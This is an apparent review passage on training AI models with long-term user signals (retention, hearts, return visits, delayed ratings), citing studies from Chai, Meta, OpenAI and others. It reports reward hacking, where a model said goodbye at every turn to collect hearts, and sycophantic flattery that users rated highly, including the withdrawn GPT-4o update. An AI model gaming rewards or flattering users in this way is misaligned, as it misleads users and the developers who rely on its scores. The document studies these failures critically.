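A simulated continuation also contains the assistant's later replies, so the label depends on which model writes them. In the first stage of COLLABLLM's training, GPT-4o wrote the assistant's side of the conversations, though the model in training was the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. A question whose answer GPT-4o can use well may waste time when Llama asks it. In the second stage, Llama wrote its own continuations. Its scores rose slightly, for example from 15.5% to 16.5% in maths, but the extra training may explain this.

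Zhang and colleagues used one model to ask the clarifying questions and another to answer after the user responded. When they merged the two into a single model, F1 fell by 1.9 to 4.1 points. The labels had measured how useful the questions were to the separate answering model.

Even if the right model writes the continuation, the labels go out of date as that model improves. This may be why Shani and colleagues saw no gain from playing out lessons. A developer can generate new continuations during training, as COLLABLLM's second stage does, but then has to keep running simulations throughout training.

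### Where looking ahead should pay

Training over a longer horizon helps little on some tasks. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on school maths problems. In one set-up, the model had a single attempt at each problem, while in the other it received a standard message after a wrong answer, telling it to reflect and try again.

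The researchers tried three ways of rewarding repeated attempts. The first trained the model on all its attempts if the last was correct, and the second trained it only on the last attempt. The third gave a correct answer on attempt $t$ a reward of $1/\log_2(t+1)$, which is 1 for the first attempt, 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third.

When the models had up to eight turns to solve a problem, those trained with repeated attempts had no clear advantage over the one trained with single attempts. They did worse than that model when the eight attempts were independent, though the declining reward narrowed the gap. Liu and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero in these tests, so the independent attempts should have been almost identical and this measure was probably close to accuracy on the first attempt. Training with repeated attempts also rewards correct answers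 that come later, so it puts less pressure on a model to get the first answer right.

This is consistent with the gains from clarifying questions. The problems already contained all the information needed to solve them, and the feedback added only that the answer was wrong. In COLLABLLM's maths test, the simulated user knew the full problem but had instructions to start with a vague request, so the assistant could get missing information by asking. Suh and colleagues' results by task fit this explanation. Compared with the role-playing simulator, the fine-tuned one raised creative writing scores on a checklist of requirements by 12.9 percentage points, but made no significant difference to maths or coding.

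Simulating a continuation should therefore help most when the user knows or wants something the conversation hasn't revealed, and when the assistant can make good use of it. The developer also needs a way to check the result without relying on the assistant's claims. Shopping with a full product table meets all three conditions. Personal advice often meets the first two, but a simulator can't look up how the user's life would have turned out.

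A developer can test whether the simulation is worth running before training on it. They can label a few hundred pairs of replies with and without continuations and see how often the label changes. If it rarely does, the extra turns add little. If it often does, the developer can have real users continue the conversation from each reply in the pairs where the label changed, and see which set of labels better predicts the users' experience.

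## Return visits and conversation length as training signals

A company can see from its logs which users come back after a conversation. If an assistant suggests lentil curry every evening, or gives advice that fails a week later, a rating of one session doesn't reflect the problem, but the user may stop visiting. Retention captures such effects without anyone defining them in advance. It also covers every user, including those who never rate anything.

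Conversation length is quicker to collect but harder to interpret. A conversation may be long because the user is absorbed in it, or because the assistant still hasn't solved the problem.

### Why companies train on a proxy

Retention gives one yes-or-no result per user, and by the time it arrives, the user may have read hundreds of replies. This makes credit assignment much harder than with a session rating. A fair test also has to keep each user on the same version of the assistant for the whole period.

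The result is noisy too. Suppose 30% of users normally stay, and a developer wants to know whether a new version raises this to 31%. The developer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of users needed in each arm of the test is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.424}{0.01^2} \approx 33{,}000$$

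where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two retention rates. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number, so a rise of half a point takes about 132,000 users per arm. If a better way of phrasing one kind of reply raises retention by a tenth of a point, the developer needs about 3.3 million.

Training involves judging a huge number of replies, so companies train on a proxy for retention. They teach a model to predict something that happens quickly, such as whether the user sends another message, and use its predictions to choose or reward replies. They then run an A/B test, randomly giving some users the new version and others the old one, to see whether retention changes.

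Conversation length works as a proxy for retention only if changes to the assistant move both in the same direction. A correlation across users isn't enough, because talkative people may have long conversations and return often whichever assistant they use. Length would then predict retention even if making conversations longer drove people away.

### Chai's labels from live conversations

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is an early example from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The paper used a version of GPT-J fine-tuned on novels and other literature. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards.

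The labels came from ordinary use of the app. One marked a reply as good if the user continued the conversation, another if the user didn't press the button that asks for a different reply, and a third only if both were true. A separate small reward model learned to predict each label from the recent conversation and the reply. The app then generated four candidate replies at every turn and showed the user the one with the highest score, while GPT-J itself stayed the same.

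Each reward model served a separate group of new users for 30 days, and a control group had no reward model. Day-30 retention is the share of users who use the app on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. The table shows changes relative to the control group.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies regenerated | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
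| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Training on predictions of whether the user would continue the conversation increased conversation length the most but retention the least. Training on predictions of whether the user would ask for another reply raised retention twice as much while barely lengthening conversations. The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way.

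Irvine and colleagues normally ran the 30-day test only on reward models that had beaten the previous best on conversation length. In this experiment, that rule would have favoured the model that was worst for retention. Their abstract says longer conversations translate into higher retention, but these results give that claim little support.

People also send another message to complain or to correct a mistake, which may explain part of the difference. The continuation label is even less suitable for practical help, because a reply that fixes a user's program may end the conversation and so be labeled a failure. Length also depends on things other than reply quality, such as speed. Adding one second of delay shortened Chai's conversations by 3%, and adding two seconds shortened them by 6.1%.

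The retention gains grew over the month, roughly with the logarithm of the number of days, so a one-week test would have underestimated them.

### Hearts and farewells

Meta's assistant lets users attach a heart, called a "love" reaction, to a reply. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained on these reactions because they wanted a signal that was plentiful enough, easy to read as positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction.

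To check the last point, they compared new users' first-day reactions with whether those users were active between days 8 and 14, adjusting for factors such as how many prompts they had sent. A 10-percentage-point increase in a user's heart ratio was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. For a user with a 30% chance of staying, 8% higher odds would mean a chance of about 31.6%. The same increase in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds.

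These are correlations between users, and people who already like the assistant may both give more hearts and return more often. Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, and the most successful training run raised that by 28%, to 0.128%. If the heart ratio is the share of replies with a heart, and if hearts did cause people to stay, this gain would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. No practical test could detect such a small change, and the paper reports no effect of the training on retention.

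Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three weights on the heart reward. Each arm of the live test covered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Love reactions in the live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
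| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is much too large to be explained by chance. The 9.7% gain is less certain because the experiment randomised users, who can each send many prompts, but the significance test treated every prompt as independent.

The rise in goodbyes is an example of reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the developer wanted. Users often give a heart as a closing gesture, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

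Chai's continuation label does the opposite by rewarding replies that keep the conversation going. Neither label depends on whether the user had finished what they came to do.

The reward model nonetheless predicted love reactions very well. Across ten versions of Meta's model that had not been trained on these reactions, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of love reactions in live use. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model, so it remains unclear whether a version that earns more love reactions also keeps more users.

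### Breadth, depth and a failed release

Meta measured repeated use more directly for the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model and reports results from seven-day A/B tests using two measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in the test, such as days, in which a user was active. Engagement depth is the average amount of use among people who used the characters at all.

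Depth, the average number of messages per user, can rise because lighter users leave. Suppose 50 users send 20 messages each in a week and another 50 send 4 each, for an average of 12. If a new version drives away half of the lighter users, the average among the remaining users rises to about 14.7, although nobody has written more. Breadth, the number of active users, would fall, so a developer needs to look at both.

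Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved engagement over the previous version. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. However, the main training signal still came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The reinforcement learning also worked on one reply at a time, using fixed conversation histories. Meta used return visits to help judge the finished versions, but not as the reward for each reply.

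Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict user behaviour, such as continuing within ten minutes or giving a thumbs up. They used two of these models to help select training examples but decided against using them as direct rewards. Users often gave the thumbs up to a concrete answer rather than to the clarifying question before it, so the thumbs-up model learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. Thumbs up also clustered at the end of conversations, where flattery and goodnights are common.

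Version 12 showed how the check can catch a proxy that has stopped working. On conversations from users, Meta's reward model scored the new version above the old one 70.7% of the time, which was unusually high. On internal conversations, it did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now try to keep a new version's win rate under the reward model below 65%. That limit is based on a handful of releases, so other companies may need a different one.

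### Choosing a chatbot's instructions by next-day return

A developer can also use retention to choose between versions of a chatbot without training on any reply. Slingshot AI did this with Ash, its mental-health chatbot. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents analysed recent conversations and proposed changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions the chatbot receives before a conversation. After clinical experts reviewed the proposals, the company tested up to three at a time against the current prompt for about 48 hours.

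The winner was the prompt with the largest gain in next-day retention, provided it passed checks for safety and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Slingshot found seven winners over eight rounds. Only two of the gains were convincing by themselves, but all seven together came to 29.4%.

This figure is too high because the prompt with the best result in a noisy test has usually also been lucky, an effect known as the winner's curse. Zhu and colleagues therefore pulled each result towards the average effect of all the prompts they had tested:

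$$\text{adjusted gain} = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(\text{observed gain} - m)$$

Here $m$ is the average effect (1.02%), $\tau$ measures how much the true effects vary (1.88%), and $s$ is the standard error of the result. The last winner had an observed gain of 6.53% with a standard error of 3.07%. The adjustment keeps only 27% of its lead over the average, so its adjusted gain is about 2.5%.

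The adjusted total is 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. It assumes that the rounds were independent, although some users may have taken part in several. Slingshot also kept no group on the original prompt, so the total comes from multiplying the separate gains rather than from one direct comparison.

Retention did not consistently favor flattery. In the fifth round, the winning change was called "Honest over agreeable", with an observed gain of 5.1%. In the fourth round, however, a prompt that asked for shorter replies had an acceptable retention result, even though 13.8% of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7% for the current prompt. Slingshot rejected it because of the separate sycophancy check, but it could have remained a candidate if retention had been the only criterion.

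Zhu and colleagues defend retention partly because the company can log it automatically, while surveys burden users and miss those who drop out. They also cite research on Ash in which people who used it more improved more on a depression questionnaire. This could be because the chatbot helps, or because people who are improving are more likely to keep using it. Zhu and colleagues call retention a convenient proxy and say they ultimately care about lasting change in mental health. A prompt that makes someone feel better in one conversation still scores lower on retention if that person doesn't return the next day.

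### Predicting a week from six hours

Live tests are slow and compete for a limited number of users, so Meta has tried to predict their results. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, September 2026) audited how well such predictions worked for one of Meta's assistants.

A classifier learns from past conversations to predict whether a user will start a new session within six hours of finishing the last one. Each new version of the assistant replies to the same 4,832 conversation histories, and the classifier scores the replies. The raw prediction is the new version's average score minus the current version's.

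A calibration step then converts this difference into an expected change in engagement, using a formula fitted to earlier experiments. The formula also uses three other facts known before the test. One is whether the new model is in a higher, lower or equal capability tier compared with the current one.

Li and colleagues held the formula fixed and compared its predictions with seven-day engagement in later experiments. The main test had 113 comparisons from eight experiments. A prediction counted as a call if its uncertainty interval excluded zero, and the call was correct if the live test showed a clear change in the same direction. F1 combines the share of calls that were correct with the share of clear live changes that were correctly called.

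| Result | Raw classifier | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 72 | 75 |
| Correct calls | 24 | 58 |
| Calls in the wrong direction | 31 | 0 |
| Calls where the live effect was unclear | 17 | 17 |
| F1, all 113 comparisons | 34.3% | 81.1% |
| F1, models from different tiers (35 comparisons) | 3.0% | 97.1% |
| F1, models from the same tier (78 comparisons) | 63.0% | 66.7% |

All 31 wrong-direction predictions were for comparisons between models from different tiers. The cause is visible in an earlier batch of 90 comparisons, which included 22 between tiers. In all 22, the classifier predicted a rise in engagement where the live test found a fall. The tier information alone gave the right direction for all 22, and removing it from the formula brought all the errors back. In these cases, calibration reversed the classifier's predictions instead of making them more precise.

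The classifier was more useful in older data, where adding it to a formula based only on the tier raised F1 from 48.2% to 77.7%. But Meta mainly wants to use the method to choose between system prompts and between checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Most of these comparisons are within one tier, where calibration improved F1 by only 3.7 points. When the researchers resampled the experiments, the improvement ranged from 0 to 11.1 points, so it may not be real.

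An invented example shows how a label based on six-hour returns can favor the weaker assistant. Suppose a weak assistant solves 60% of users' problems and a strong one solves 90%. Of the users whose problem is not solved, 50% return within six hours to try again, but only 40% are still active a week later. Of those whose problem is solved, 20% return within six hours and 70% are active a week later.

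| Assistant | Return within six hours | Active a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 32% | 58% |
| Strong | 23% | 67% |

A perfect predictor of six-hour returns would score the weak assistant higher, and more data would only increase its confidence in that ranking. Li and colleagues don't establish that this problem caused Meta's errors. The classifier may also have misjudged replies from models unlike those in its training data. Either way, predicting individual sessions well did not guarantee that the classifier could predict the effects of changing the assistant.

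Calibration can correct such errors when past experiments include similar changes. Here, the past experiments included comparisons between tiers, which showed that such comparisons needed a different treatment. They would have provided no comparable evidence about a new kind of change, such as giving the assistant a memory of earlier sessions. Li and colleagues made all their predictions before the live tests, but they decided to separate the results by tier after they knew the outcomes.

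Simulating a few more turns may help. In one set of 130 comparisons, scoring three simulated follow-up turns raised F1 from 68.2% to 81.9%, but extending to eight turns lowered it to 76.2%. In a broader set of 218 comparisons, the gain from three turns was 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7. The best number of turns remains uncertain.

Results after three days and seven days agreed well. None of the 286 comparisons showed a clear rise at one point and a clear fall at the other. A shorter live test might therefore be enough to predict the seven-day result, but these results do not show what happens after a month.

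### What the logs leave out

A randomised test can show that a new version caused more people to return, but not why. People may return because the assistant is useful, because they depend on it, because their employer requires it, or because its last answer was wrong. Li and colleagues state that engagement is not user welfare, and that their six-hour label can't distinguish people who return because the assistant helped from those who return because it didn't.

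The test also does not show which reply made the difference, or which change did if a new version alters tone, accuracy and speed together. A developer could test each change separately, but each test needs tens of thousands of users.

The people who leave are the hardest to learn about. Someone who finished planning a wedding with an assistant and someone who gave up after three bad answers can look the same in the logs, since both stop visiting. A developer could survey them, but those who reply may differ from those who don't. The next round of training conversations also comes from people who stayed, so each new version suits them a little better, and the needs of those who left drop out of the data.

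### Whether returning shows that people benefit

The case for retention is that people learn from experience, which makes it harder to mislead them repeatedly and still keep them as users. A misleading shopping chatbot, like the one Liang and colleagues tested, can get a good rating at the end of a conversation, but a customer who has brought home the wrong television has a reason not to ask it again.

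In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI adds that in many cases "less time in the product is a sign it worked" and that people who benefit will want to keep subscribing.

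Separating return visits from time spent is sensible, and Chai's results support it, since the reward model that lengthened conversations most did least for retention. But OpenAI's statement describes what the company pays attention to, not how it calculates rewards in training. In the same statement, OpenAI says it had withdrawn an update that made the model too agreeable and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. A commercial incentive to keep subscribers also favours usefulness only while subscribers stay because the model is useful.

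The main objection is that people often do things they would rather not do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan consider an online platform that aims only to make its users better off but has to infer what they want from what they do. If users' choices in the moment conflict with their considered preferences, even this platform can increase engagement while making them worse off, so better intentions wouldn't solve the problem.

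A standard model of self-control from economics makes the conflict precise. Suppose opening a chat late at night is worth $x$ to the user immediately and costs them $c$ the next day in lost sleep. In the moment, they give everything in the future a reduced weight $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, so they open the chat whenever

$$x > \kappa c$$

If they decide the day before, both the pleasure and the lost sleep are in the future. The reduced weight applies to both and cancels out, so they would plan to open the chat only if $x > c$. If $x$ is between $\kappa c$ and $c$, they return every night even though they would have chosen in advance not to.

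With $x = 2$, $c = 3$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, the user compares 2 with 1.5 and opens the chat. Each visit leaves them worse off by 1, so 30 nights leave them worse off by 30, while the company records perfect retention. A retention test also can't distinguish a change that harms the user from one that helps them if both turn someone who stayed away into someone who returns every night. For example, raising $x$ from 1.4 to 2 makes the chat more tempting without reducing the lost sleep, so the user returns and is worse off, while reducing $c$ from 5 to 1 brings the same person back and makes them better off.

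Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan similarly conclude that, for engagement in general, whether an increase helps users depends on what caused it. In their model, engagement can also climb steadily until users suddenly quit, because someone who can't resist the next item may still be able to decide not to open the app. A seven-day test could therefore record a series of successes before users quit.

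People may keep using a chatbot even after learning from experience that it harms them. For example, someone may regret every late night spent chatting and still open the chat again. Retention is therefore better evidence of benefit for a tool that people use deliberately, such as a tax assistant, than for a companion they turn to when tired or upset.

A developer can look for the conflict by letting people decide ahead of time. For example, the app could ask users in the morning how long they want to chat that evening and offer to hold them to it. If many choose a limit well below their usual use, their visits overstate how much they want the product. If few choose a limit, that would be weaker evidence that there is no conflict, since some people don't expect to need one.

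## What users report after weeks of use

Return visits don't show whether users are glad they came back or regret the time they spent. Developers could instead ask users a few weeks later, once they have had time to see how the advice turned out. But assistants learn mostly from immediate approval, so it matters how closely that approval matches later judgements and outcomes.

### The GPT-4o update

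On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Four days later, the company began withdrawing it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

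An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.8 higher on the thumbs signal. If the main signal has a weight of 0.9 and the thumbs signal 0.1, the frank reply wins by 0.19. With the same scores but weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering reply wins by 0.03.

OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good before the release. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it decided to launch based on the positive numbers.

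The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a model within days even after it passes an A/B test based on user approval, but not that the thumbs data caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI has not published a comparison with the same update without the thumbs signal. There is also no evidence that anyone's opinion of the model worsened over time, since the people who objected after the release may not have been the ones who liked it in the A/B test.

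In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. It didn't define long-term satisfaction, which could mean a survey, a later rating or a renewed subscription. The more specific promises in its second post mostly concern checks before release: testing for sycophancy, offering volunteers an optional trial, and blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B test looks good. Later in 2025, in its statement on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI said it was still working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

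### Flattering advice

Controlled experiments give firmer evidence that people prefer flattering advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

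The table gives the estimated effect of the flattering version, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | First imagined-conflict experiment | Second imagined-conflict experiment | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

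People approved more of the flattering version and were more inclined to return to it, so a developer who used either signal would train the model to flatter. People who had read flattering replies were also less likely to apologise or admit fault in letters to the other person in the conflict: 50% did so, compared with 75% of the others.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People rated the supposed AI replies lower and trusted them less, but flattery changed their view of the conflict just as much. Advice can therefore get a mediocre rating and still influence people.

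The live chat is less clear evidence of harm than the imagined conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, whatever the user had done, according to an earlier version of the paper with the same title. Nobody had judged who was right in these real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to become more confident. The study also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the gap in ratings could reflect dislike of the critical one. All measurements came straight after the exchange, so it is unknown whether people felt differently a month later or whether any relationships suffered.

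### Four weeks with a friendlier model

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 3,534 people in the UK for about a month in two trials. In the longer trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and they rated it after each of the 20 sessions. The other 1,506 had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

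To control the model's friendliness precisely, the researchers used a steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity while it writes. Adding the vector to Llama-3.1-70B made the model warmer, more personal and more likely to claim feelings and experiences, while subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five strengths, from −1 to +1, and each participant talked with the model about either personal matters or UK politics.

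The table compares people who used relationship-seeking models (strengths above zero) with those who used relationship-avoiding ones (below zero). The figures are points on a scale from 0 to 100, except for the two health measures, which are in standard deviations (SD).

| Measure in the four-week trial | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | +11 |
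| Engaging, twentieth session | +4 |
| Helpful, average over the month | +0.2 (no detectable difference) |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Felt understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (no detectable difference) |

The relationship-seeking models' lead in engagingness shrank as their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session and those of the relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19. At first, users had therefore underrated the relationship-avoiding models at least as much as they had overrated the relationship-seeking ones.

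The warmer model kept its lead, however, so a developer who trained on first-session ratings alone would still choose the style that people found more engaging in the twentieth session. Those ratings overstate the later lead, which matters when engagement has to be weighed against something else. Suppose the colder model is also more accurate, and the developer considers the extra accuracy worth 6 points of engagingness. With accuracy counted, the warmer model is ahead by 5 points in the first session, but the colder one is ahead by 2 by the twentieth. On the measured trend, the colder model moves ahead at around the fifteenth session.

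People found the model most engaging at a warmth strength of +0.5 and liked it less at +1. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models from many developers on the same scale, and the median model released in 2025 was equivalent to a strength of about +0.28.

The health measures were standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact, which participants completed before and after the month. The 95% interval for the effect on emotional health runs from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so a large average benefit or harm is unlikely. Relationship-seeking models improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points more than relationship-avoiding ones, but this benefit faded over the month. The relationship-seeking models would therefore have looked successful if judged only by how people felt at the end of a session.

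People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly lower emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. They did no worse than people who had only one session, while the politics group did better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal conversations may have taken the place of something more useful without being harmful in themselves. The comparison with people who had one session is weaker than the others because the researchers didn't assign people to the two trials at random.

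### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the urge to seek it out or continue it. The two usually rise and fall together, but someone can keep checking an app they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the model, and wanting mainly by separation distress, or how sad people felt when the week's conversations ended.

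Average separation distress rose by about 1.9 points per week across all the models, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Participants' sense that the model understood them fell by 1.7 points per week. The researchers sorted participants into four groups by each person's trends.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants | What a developer would probably see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | 45.2% | Better ratings and more visits |
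| Falls | Falls | 18.1% | Worse ratings and fewer visits |
| Rises | Does not rise | 13.8% | Better ratings without more visits |
| Falls | Rises | 23.0% | Worse ratings but more visits |

The last column is an inference, because Kirk and colleagues paid people to attend and so could not measure voluntary return visits. It suggests why session ratings and retention can disagree. Ratings mainly reflect liking and return visits mainly reflect wanting, and neither shows whether someone is better off. For people in the last group, a developer who tracked only retention would see growing success while those users enjoyed the product less.

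For about every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking model rather than a relationship-avoiding one, one more ended up in the last group. The evidence for this is modest (one-sided p = 0.025). Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, so some of it may be ordinary sadness at an ending.

At the end, people could also take extra time to say goodbye to the model, and 44% did. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session, but the average rate was no higher for relationship-seeking models than for relationship-avoiding ones. Given the overall pattern, Kirk and colleagues think it more likely that the conversations displace better uses of time than that they are addictive.

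### Asking again after the advice has been used

A developer can ask users to judge a reply again once they have acted on it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension called BITE that does this. When someone finishes a conversation with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on a topic such as travel, shopping or homework, BITE asks them to rate qualities such as accuracy, relevance and trust. It then monitors their Gmail for a message on the same topic, such as a booking confirmation. When one arrives, BITE shows the original conversation again and asks whether they would now rate it differently.

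BITE decides whether an email matches a conversation by comparing the sets of distinct words in each, $A$ and $B$:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The follow-up appears if $J$ is above 0.5, which favours some conversations over others. An email with 100 distinct words can't score above about 0.17 against a conversation with 600, even if all 100 appear in the conversation. A short confirmation that follows a long planning session would therefore never trigger a second rating.

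Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and the users rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. Accuracy ratings changed in 23 cases and fell in 20. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the evidence for it is weak because the researchers tested several qualities and the 71 pairs of ratings came from eight people.

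One participant explained that they had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, until a colleague pointed out that the policy had been repealed. Another raised their rating after checking a reply against research papers. A second judgement can thus correct a first impression upwards or downwards when the user has learned something in the meantime.

Three other papers from 2026 argue for longer measurement. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) use "alignment myopia" to mean training that relies on what users prefer in the moment and neglects later consequences. They point out that the same behaviour can help now and harm later. For example, an assistant that does a student's difficult thinking saves effort today but may leave the student less able to do it alone.

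In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call for records of many sessions from the same people, along with established questionnaires about matters such as loneliness, dependence and confidence. They also discuss having a language model estimate the questionnaire scores from what users write, which would avoid repeated surveys, but warn that these estimates can be poor substitutes unless researchers check them carefully against users' own answers.

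Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being, using delayed outcomes such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal. Users could choose whether the assistant carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them as a coach would. The researchers acknowledge that delayed outcomes make credit assignment difficult.

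The works discussed here differ in how far they have gone towards training on later judgements.

| Work | What people judged, and when | Used to train an assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Single replies, during use | Yes, as one of several rewards |
| RLHS | A simulated judge saw a simulated outcome | Yes |
| Kirk and colleagues | Sessions, attachment and health over four weeks | No |
| BITE | The same conversation twice, about two days apart | No |
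| Anderson, Denton and Mitchell, each with colleagues | Proposals for later judgements and outcomes | No |

None of these works trained an assistant on what real users said weeks later. RLHS comes closest, but it used simulated outcomes for training, and the people who later tested its chatbots learned the results within minutes.

The simplest way to do that would be to treat the later judgement as a delayed session rating. A few thousand users could answer follow-up questions, and a model could learn to predict their answers from the conversations. The developer would then use the predictions as rewards for everyone else's conversations, much as Jiang and colleagues did with outcomes in IterPO.

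The prediction is limited by the evidence in the conversation. If an assistant claims that a television has 8K resolution, the transcript reads the same whether the claim is true or false. A week later the customer knows whether it was true, but a reward model without the product's specifications cannot distinguish the two cases. It could learn that confident claims about televisions often lead to regret, and would then give true claims lower scores as well.

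### Memory, missing answers and other causes

When users are asked in May about a conversation in April, they may remember only its ending, as the peak–end rule suggests, or confuse it with a later one. BITE helps by showing them the original conversation and, with their permission, a summary of related browsing. But a user who knows that a plan failed may decide that its flaws were obvious all along. It helps to ask about facts, such as whether the user booked the trip and what it cost, before asking whether the advice was good.

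Dropout can distort the result even when everyone who answers is honest and remembers well. Suppose an assistant helped 700 of 1,000 users, and 80% of those it helped answer the survey, compared with 40% of the rest. The developer receives 560 favourable answers and 120 unfavourable ones, and concludes that the assistant helped 82% of users, when it actually helped 70%. Surveying more people in the same way would give the same wrong figure with greater confidence. If the developer knows only that 320 people did not reply, it can say that the true share is between 56% and 88%.

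Paying participants reduces this problem. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 91% of the people who had at least one session reached the end, and dropout did not differ between the versions of the model. But Mitchell and colleagues note that people who agree to scheduled conversations may differ from ordinary users and may behave differently when they know researchers are recording them.

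The last difficulty is knowing what caused a low well-being score, since an illness or a break-up could be responsible. Random assignment deals with this on average, because both should be about equally common among users of each version. Asking the same questions at the start also helps a great deal. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the interval for emotional health was ±0.05 standard deviations, and it would have been roughly twice as wide if they had compared only the final scores of about 800 people on each side.

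Like retention, a user's judgement after weeks of use applies to a whole version of the assistant. After twenty sessions with ten replies each, one final judgement would cover 200 replies. Delayed judgements are therefore much better suited to choosing between a few finished versions than to scoring individual replies.

### When the user has changed

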